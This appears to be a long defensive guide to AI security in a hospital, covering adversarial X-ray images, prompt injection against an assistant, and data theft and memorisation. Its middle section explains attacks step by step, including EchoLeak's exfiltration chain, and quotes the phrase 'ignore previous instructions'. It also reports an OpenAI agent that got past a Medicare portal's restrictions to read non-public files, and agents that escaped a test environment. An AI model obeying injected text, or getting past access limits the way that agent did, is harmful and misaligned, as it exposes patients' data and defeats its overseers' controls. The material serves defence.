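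If a fraudster alters a pneumonia image before it reaches the hospital, and the classifier returns "clear" for 90% of the noisy copies, the altered image gets the same certified radius, 0.64, as an unaltered one with the same result. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other protections. They also note that certificates can help an attacker work out where to search, so the hospital should not show them to outsiders.

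Rotating or shifting an X-ray slightly can change many pixels a great deal, which puts the image outside the radius even though a radiologist would read it the same way. Researchers have built certificates for some of these changes, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that existing certificates cannot cover every way of altering an input. The paper's method protects the image given to a model that accepts both images and text, but not the text.

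Certificates are more informative on a test set whose correct labels the hospital knows. The model's accuracy on that set under any attack within a given radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet, is at least the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified at that radius. The hospital could put that figure in a contract or use it to compare suppliers.

### How well defended models perform

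The best-known public comparison is *RobustBench*, a leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It reports ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of RobustBench's defended models with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

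| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Without a defence, robust accuracy is close to zero. RobustBench's leaderboard page from late 2020, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none after the attacks. Defences help a great deal, but changes of at most 8/255 (about 0.03) still reverse roughly one in five of the best model's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and two in five on CIFAR-100.

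Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The best leaderboard entry was at about 66% in late 2020 and at 75% as of July 2026. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so researchers may have done better elsewhere. How much ordinary accuracy a defended model loses depends on which undefended model it is compared with. On ImageNet, defended models were on average 17.9 percentage points behind the best undefended model, but only 8.5 points behind undefended models of the same design.

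None of these images are X-rays, so the table does not give the robust accuracy of the hospital's classifier. Even a high score would not mean that the classifier classifies X-rays the way a radiologist does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that robust ImageNet models still do not sort images the way people do.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

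Suppose the hospital blurs every image slightly before classification. The blur removes some of the changes an attacker has prepared for sharp images. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and look for changes that survive it. This adaptive attack is the one that matters, because attackers can learn about the blur from suppliers' manuals or former staff.

A defence can also pass a standard test without removing the weakness. If the hospital rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it fails. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search, or by preparing the image on another model.

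Published defences have a poor record. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty that passed peer review but later proved ineffective. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) finds that defences often fail soon after release, mainly because their developers did not test them thoroughly against adaptive attacks. Four of the defences on RobustBench's 2020 page had a robust accuracy below 2%, and two of those had been published at leading conferences. Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 46% for their adversarially trained model, and the same page lists it at 44%.

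Breaking a defence used to take an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it unaided, and in early 2025 the agents broke a minority of the defences in real research code. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the hospital should not assume that attackers lack the skill.

The hospital cannot rely on RobustBench for adaptive tests. The benchmark's maintainers explain that these tests take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, and they invite outsiders to submit their own. The hospital should therefore pay an independent team to attack its classifier, and give the team the weights, the code and a full description of the defences. The test itself would seem faulty if accuracy did not fall to about zero when the team could change pixels without limit, or if an attack with full knowledge did worse than one without it. In either case, the team is probably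 missing attacks that a better search would find.

### Who would gain by deceiving the X-ray classifier

Finlayson and colleagues identify several parties with a financial motive to deceive medical classifiers. A doctor paid for each procedure could make healthy images look diseased. An insurer could hide mild disease to avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company could make tumours look smaller in a trial. These scenarios are hypothetical, but Finlayson and colleagues also cite a real case of medical fraud, in which a Florida dermatologist received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

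In each scenario, somebody makes a payment or approves a treatment based on the classifier's output. The hospital's classifier only decides which images radiologists read first, so a fraudster gains little from fooling it. A clinic might still want its own patients' images read sooner, and an extortionist might try to scramble the queue. The motive for fraud would be much stronger if an insurer began to accept the classifier's output as proof of pneumonia. The hospital can refuse to supply the output for that purpose, or it can revise its threat model before agreeing.

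The next step is to examine where an attacker could alter an image. Pal and colleagues name the stages before classification, the software that processes images, and the connections between systems. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image as soon as they take it, so that the classifier's software can reject any file that no longer matches its hash. This would stop most attacks on the hospital's own images at little cost. It would not stop an attack that uses a patch attached to the equipment, because the scanner would hash the image with the patch already in it.

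Images from other clinics have no such protection unless those clinics also hash or sign them. The hospital can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, since chest X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints. That would catch a fraudster who submits somebody else's X-ray, but not one who slightly alters the right patient's. It is safer to give outside images a fixed place in the queue, whatever the classifier returns.

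The hospital should also limit the harm from a wrong answer. It can require a radiologist to read every image within a set time, such as four hours, even if the classifier has labeled it clear. It can also hide the classifier's output until the radiologist has recorded a reading, because a false "clear" could draw attention away from a real shadow on the lung. Both rules work equally well when the classifier makes an error without being manipulated.

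The hospital should ask the independent team to report missed pneumonias and false alarms separately. If sick patients are a small part of the test set, the classifier could have an overall accuracy of 80% under attack and still miss most of them. The team should try patches, rotations and redrawn images as well as tiny pixel changes, and repeat the tests whenever the hospital retrains the classifier or changes how it prepares images.

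Because the hospital has hashes, a waiting limit and radiologists who read every scan, it may decide that it does not need adversarial training, which would probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients. A clinic that planned to send patients home based on the classifier's answer alone would have much more reason to use adversarial training. It would also have good reason to reconsider the plan, because after such training, attacks can still change one in five correct answers on the easier benchmarks.

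## Limiting what hidden instructions can make an AI agent do

An altered X-ray can make the hospital's classifier give a wrong answer, but the classifier only labels images. The assistant searches records and sends replies, so an indirect prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in an email, can make it act. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

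### Why a model can treat a message as an order

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, such as in the surname box, and poorly written software passes it to the database along with the software's own commands. Programmers can prevent this by having the software send its command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command.

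Language models offer no such separation, because they predict each token from a single stream of text. Developers can put labels around a patient's message and train the model to ignore orders inside them. But the labels are tokens too, and the trained model can still sometimes follow those orders. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and receives one containing a hidden instruction to approve it.

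David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a component that someone without authority can trick into using its own authority for them. For example, a stranger isn't allowed to search a hospital's records, but the hospital's AI assistant is, and the stranger can write to the assistant. In the worst case, he says, a successful injection is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The hospital can therefore estimate the possible damage without knowing anything about the model, by imagining a stranger using every tool the assistant has.

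### EchoLeak and the Manus email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which worked like this:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through.
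2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. Its answer included the address of an image on the attacker's server, with confidential text inside the address. A filter that removed outside links missed this one because of the way it was written.
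4. The employee's program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer. A further rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch addresses elsewhere on request, and it carried the text to the attacker.

The employee did not click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published it in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

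OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks as needing both a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, here the email, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, here the automatic loading of images. Microsoft had defended both, but the attack got through a gap in each defence. A chat window that never loaded outside images would have kept the data in, even if the email had completely misled the model.

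In 2026 the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to users' Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised a plain malicious instruction in an email and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual notation. Manus ran the code on its server while decoding the text, and warned the user only afterwards. To prevent this, a check on an action has to finish before the action starts. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

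Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their attacks included one on Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and one that planted false entries in an agent's memory.

### How often attacks succeed

The newest models resist far more attacks than those of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs online competitions in attacking AI systems. The company used 1,810 attacks from these competitions on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. In July, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a similar collection, which contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

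| Test | Model | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |

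GPT-5.6 Sol got different results in the two tests, so a buyer cannot conclude from Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% that Astra is four times as easy to deceive. Both tests also use fixed collections of attacks. The attackers had not studied the model under test and could not revise attacks that failed, whereas a determined criminal would do both.

OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth. In Gray Swan's test, it fell to about a third. The tests measure different things, but OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so familiarity with that attacker probably explains some of the larger improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates are not the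 probability of a breach in real use.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which writes a new injection for each case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how Gray Swan recorded 85 agents at work, replayed each recording on the model under test and inserted Shade's text at a point an outsider could reach. This is closer to a real attack. But Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its injections may work better on those than on others, and the report advises caution in comparing models.

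Independent researchers have measured much higher rates, mostly on older models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks on undefended agents succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and its successor GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small, cheap GPT-5-Nano failed in only 8.4%. A hospital cannot infer a model's resistance to these attacks from its general ability. It needs test results for the exact version it uses, and new results whenever the supplier changes that version.

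### What repetition does to a small chance

An attacker who fails can send another message. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. *AgentCanary* (2026), another test of agents, also points out that even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents handle more outside text.

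Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a November 2025 model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. One likely reason for the difference is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time at half of all hospitals and never at the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each hospital, the attacker has succeeded at only 43% of them. A vulnerable hospital has an 87% chance of being compromised, and no hospital knows in advance which half it belongs to.

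Attackers can also succeed less often than the tests suggest. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret by email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But many were no doubt crude, and Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

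### Training and filtering

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions much as they train image classifiers on altered images. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for its browser agent. An attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, repeating this several times. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that worked. In one of them, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

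The supplier does this training, so it costs the hospital nothing, and the assistant can still do every useful task. But the training is not guaranteed to work, and the hospital can't inspect or repeat it.

A filter examines text before the model reads it. The simplest kind looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can keep rewording. A second language model can judge the text's meaning instead, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small one misses instructions hidden in puzzles or role-play that the larger model it protects can decode, while an equally capable one makes every request slower and more expensive. According to OpenAI, the best injections now resemble scams aimed at people, so detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and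 worked on ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests in 2025.

Filters can still help a lot when developers combine them with a check on actions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, and never when one program scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. That is an excellent result, though zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar ones. It also applies only to products with both programs switched on, and the hospital may not get them if it connects the same model to its own software.

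### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

The remaining defences limit what an agent can do after an injection has worked. David C considers them the most important, as long as ordinary software enforces them, because that software applies the same rules whatever the message contains.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its task requires. David C describes a simple version, from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This rules out much of what makes agents attractive, such as sorting outside mail and acting on it with the owner's full powers. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, notes that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities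 of AI agents".

Confirmation means a person approves an action before it happens. ChatGPT, for instance, checks whether an action would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either blocks the action or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it. This method rules out unattended work, and it fails if people approve requests without reading them.

It also matters whether the model or the software around it enforces the confirmation. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and no attacker, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, and Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve. A written policy is also just more text for the model to follow, so an attacker can try to override it with injected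 instructions. If the mail program blocks every message until a nurse presses a button, the attacker has to deceive the nurse to get a message sent.

A third approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. Suppose a patient writes, "Send my last blood result to the doctor named in this letter." The first model receives only that request and turns it into a short program: find the result, get the address from the letter, and send the result to the address. The second model reads the letter and returns the address, but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

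If the letter contains a hidden order to send every record in the building, the order has no effect, because the program has no such step. If the letter gives a false address, a rule can make the interpreter stop and ask the patient before sending anything, because the interpreter tracks that the address came from an outside document. CaMeL cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever this letter asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the letter. It also does not stop a letter from distorting a summary of its own contents.

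Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described simpler designs later in 2025. In the strictest, the model chooses actions from a fixed list and never sees the results. This suits a menu of services, but the agent cannot discuss the results with the user. Another design fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, so the agent cannot change its plan if it finds something unexpected. In a third, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. One poisoned document then cannot affect how the others are read, but the agent also cannot make connections between documents.

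### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be mitigated as properly as SQL injection has been. He advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the task. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, because developers had built databases into websites without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into so many products.

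OpenAI took much the same view in December 2025, when it described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. In March 2026, it put more emphasis on design and recommended giving an agent the same controls as a human employee in the same job. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, although using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

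Measurements since then support OpenAI's optimism about how often attacks succeed, but they don't undermine David C's argument that there is no guarantee against them. For a hospital, that guarantee matters more when one successful attack could expose thousands of records. A low success rate may be enough if the worst outcome is a misplaced appointment.

### The hospital's assistant, redesigned

In the new design, the patient logs in to the hospital's website, and the software opens only that patient's record instead of letting the assistant search every patient's record. The search tool has no field for a name. An injection in the patient's message can retrieve only what the patient is already entitled to see.

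Text from other people can still reach the assistant, because a record contains letters from outside clinics and documents patients upload. The hospital therefore restricts each task separately.

| Task | Limit that the software enforces | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Search covers the logged-in patient's record only | Comparisons between patients |
| Reading an outside letter | A model without tools copies dates, drugs and doses into a form | Automatic action on the letter's requests |
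| Booking an appointment | Free slots only, and the patient confirms | Bookings without the patient present |
| Sending a record elsewhere | Recipient from the hospital's directory, and a nurse approves | Transfers at night |
| Displaying a reply | Plain text on the website, with no images or outside links | Links to useful websites |

The measure in the last row blocks the route that EchoLeak used to send data out. The assistant also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an instruction planted in one conversation cannot carry over to the next patient's.

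The hospital should require the nurse's approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If the assistant handles 400 messages a day and a nurse spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than two hours and the nurse will soon stop reading closely. If only 20 messages need approval, the nurse can spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. The approval screen should show the exact data, the recipient and the document that prompted the request, because a summary written by the manipulated model could hide the problem.

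An attacker usually needs several attempts, so the software should limit how many messages each account can send and alert staff when it refuses a request. David C points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attack early.

No limit on the assistant's tools would prevent a maliciously altered letter from leading it to give wrong advice, such as telling a patient to double a dose. The assistant should therefore answer questions about doses by showing the prescription as the hospital's own doctor entered it, and refer any further questions to a nurse.

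The hospital can test the limits separately from the model. A tester takes the model's place and issues any tool calls they choose, including ones the model is unlikely to make. If the tester can reach a second patient's record, the design is flawed, however well the model scores against injections. Once the limits pass this test, the independent team that attacks the classifier can also attack the complete assistant and count how many attempts each success takes.

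## Keeping stored and memorised personal data from being stolen

The limits on the assistant's tools stop only an attacker who goes through the assistant. A thief can also copy the database behind it, its chat logs, or a backup that a supplier holds. The classifier is also a risk, because the hospital trained it on patients' X-rays. It may retain traces of those images, and someone might recover them without reaching the archive.

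### How stored data get out

Thieves rarely need to know anything about machine learning to steal personal data from an AI system. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to other systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had copied the data before that.

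In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got into the system that McDonald's restaurants used to screen job applicants with a chatbot. An old test account at the supplier, Paradox.ai, accepted "123456" as both user name and password. They could then open other applicants' chats by changing a number in a request, and these numbers went up to about 64 million. Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed only a few applicants' details and that nobody else had used the account.

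In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker had targeted Mixpanel's staff with deceptive text messages. The stolen file contained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel but did not say how many people the file covered.

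Patients can also be tricked into exposing their own data. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, recorded seven breaches from malicious or criminal acts in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, most involved people who had given their login details to someone impersonating the agency.

### Flaws that AI finds, and agents that break in

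AI has made it much easier to find flaws in ordinary software. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. In one, PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data and jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. A carefully prepared request can exploit this error. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* notes that an attacker could read passwords and access keys from the server's memory.

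A researcher at the security company Calif found the bug in August with an OpenAI model, as Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports. Experts had known of this type of bug for decades but thought it too hard to exploit. Wiz's researchers said that building a working attack had been barely within human ability, and that AI models had made it substantially easier. OpenAI had paid for the audit to help defenders, but criminals can use similar models. Before the announcement, Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws, and it does not know how the attackers learned of them.

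Many websites could not install the fix straight away. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations were on unsupported versions. The hospital therefore needs an up-to-date list of the software it runs, and someone who can install an emergency fix within hours. The NCSC advised organisations to consider taking offline anything they could not fix at once. The hospital can do that only if patients have another way to get help, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which adapts the EU expert group's questions for organisations that handle personal data, includes a question about this kind of fallback plan.

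AI agents have also broken into systems without a criminal directing them. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent on questions about public spending on medicines. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal held national totals and no individual medical histories. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records.

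The breach took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The government's systems had not detected it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's plan to make such reports compulsory. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that other OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed that incident in July.

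The Medicare portal leaked no patient data because it held none. A hospital that publishes waiting times or infection rates can likewise keep those figures on a separate server with no connection to the underlying patient records.

### Protecting the stored records

The less personal data the hospital collects and shares, the less there is to steal. The assistant does not need a patient's home address to answer a question about a blood test, so the software can leave the address out of what it sends to the language model's supplier. It can also replace the patient's name with a code that only the hospital can translate. The remaining text may still identify someone with an unusual history, but anyone who stole it from the supplier would have to work out who the patient was.

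The hospital should also delete data as soon as it no longer needs them. If the assistant handles 400 messages a day and the hospital keeps its logs for three years, a thief who copies them gets 438,000 messages, compared with 12,000 if the hospital keeps them for only 30 days. The law usually requires hospitals to keep medical records for years, but they can delete the chat logs once staff have copied anything clinically important into the record. Backups and suppliers' copies have to be deleted too. The contract with the supplier should set a time limit, though a court can override it. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case, and the order applied to new conversations until September.

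Next, the hospital should restrict who and what can open the remaining data. Staff should need proof of identity beyond a password, and test accounts should never have access to real records. The database should also enforce its own limits rather than rely on the website to enforce them. For example, it could release a record only when it receives a short-lived pass that the login system issued to that patient. An intruder who took over the website through a flaw like PHP's could then read only the records of patients who are logged in or who log in later. If the database didn't require the pass, the intruder could copy every record in the hospital within minutes.

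Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects data on a stolen disk, in an intercepted message or in a lost backup, provided the key was kept somewhere else. It does not stop an intruder with a working login, because the system decrypts the data for them as it would for a nurse. If the hospital encrypts each patient's chat log with a separate key, it can also delete a log from every backup at once by destroying that log's key.

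A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them, so anyone who can read the server's memory can read the data. Some processors can reduce this risk by encrypting a program's memory and isolating it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The supplier could run the language model this way so that its own administrators could not read patients' messages. Before sending any data, the hospital's software would request a signed hash of the loaded program from the processor. If the hash matched the approved program, the hospital would release the decryption key.

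This hardware doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program from reading everything that program can read. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, so the hospital still has to trust the people who can enter the supplier's data centre.

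Finally, the hospital should log every time a person or program opens a record, and store the log where neither can alter it. The log should identify the record without copying its contents, since a copy could be stolen too. Someone also has to act on the log. A rule could alert staff when one account opens 50 records in an hour, or when a nurse opens the record of a patient on a ward where she does not work. The alert comes too late to protect records already stolen, but it can prevent the theft of many more.

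### What a model retains of its training data

All these measures protect files, but a model trained on the files can retain some of their contents in its weights, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction is a narrower term for getting the model to reproduce memorised data in its output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that language models memorise some but not all of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of a novel from a commercial model, although most of their attempts on other books recovered far less.

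Models can also memorise medical records, even though these are shorter and rarer than famous novels. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut hospital system to help with diagnosis. The model's first suggestion was the right diagnosis in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. When the team gave the model the beginning of each training record, its continuations contained 3,192 identifying details from those records, including 901 names.

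The model reproduced more of a record when the team supplied a longer opening. The share of continuations containing 30 consecutive tokens from the record rose from 2.3% after a 50-token opening to 28.2% after a 500-token one. The model had reached 7.2% on the longer openings before fine-tuning, so some of the matches were standard phrases that any medical model could predict. An outsider would also need part of a patient's record to use this attack. A former employee might have that, as might a relative who has seen one letter.

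Removing names first would help, but Li and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They read 200 outputs that closely resembled the training records and found 30 identifying details that their automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol problems and family deaths. Memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model's diagnoses were still improving. The hospital therefore could not have prevented memorisation just by stopping training when accuracy peaked.

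Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Developers often remove exact copies for this reason, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that near-copies also increase memorisation. They planted 100-token passages and altered versions of them in the training data of four small models. A version with 10 tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy did. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a few words, so a long hospital stay can put dozens of near-copies into one patient's record.

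### Telling memory from a good guess

A model that correctly continues a patient's record may be using general medical knowledge rather than memorised data. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model that predicts the next event in a medical history. Given only a patient's age and other basic facts, it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. Given the first 50 entries of the history, it exceeded that rate for 202 patients in the mental health test, and 72% of those predictions were right.

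Some of these predictions had a medical explanation. In one case the model predicted HIV from an abnormal count of immune cells, much as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in a 48-year-old when it was given little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case as possible memorisation, but alcohol is a common cause of falls, so the prediction could also have been a guess.

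The way to find out is to run the same test on patients the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a formal procedure. The tester scores each record by the probability that the model gives to its real continuation. If N comparable unseen records get scores too, and k of them score at least as high as the patient's record, the tester calculates

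p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If a patient's record scores higher than all 99 unseen records, its p-value is 0.01. As long as the unseen records are comparable, a record the model had not memorised would score that high at most 1% of the time.

Testing a model on text outside its training data as well as text in it can greatly change the estimate of how much it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues gave a language model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so about a quarter as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it, so without the comparison, many lucky guesses would have been counted as memorised. They also found passages from books that a model had clearly memorised but was so unlikely to produce that no realistic number of attempts would extract them.

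Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared seen and unseen patients throughout. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on the histories of 228,508 patients and tested it in three ways:

- Reconstruction: They gave the model the earlier part of a history and had it fill in the next 100 entries. With long openings, it got 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more of them right for patients in the training data.
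- Disclosure: They chose patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each history to single out one person. The best version of the model predicted depression in 16.4% of its attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for the others.
- Canaries: They trained a second copy after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every history. Nothing medical predicts such a label, so only memory can help. The copy's AUROC for the right label was 0.549, where guessing gives 0.5.

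The same team deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recalled their labels almost perfectly. This result shows that the canary test can detect strong memorisation, and it is also a warning to hospitals, whose data collections are often small. Li and colleagues' model had about 160 times as many parameters as Stibbe and colleagues' main model and was trained on less than a twentieth as many patients. These differences probably explain much of the gap between their results.

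### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference reveals less than extraction but is easier to attempt. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so an insurer who holds a customer's X-ray could submit it to the hospital's classifier and see how confident the answer is. Some images are easy for any model, so a careful attacker also trains reference models without the image and checks whether the hospital's classifier is unusually confident compared with them.

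Membership inference attacks work much better on some models than on others. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes an attack on a small language model trained on 7 million examples. Even with 256 reference models, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. Fine-tuned models are more exposed because they train on fewer examples, often several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 for a new method. On one dataset, the method identified 19.8% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

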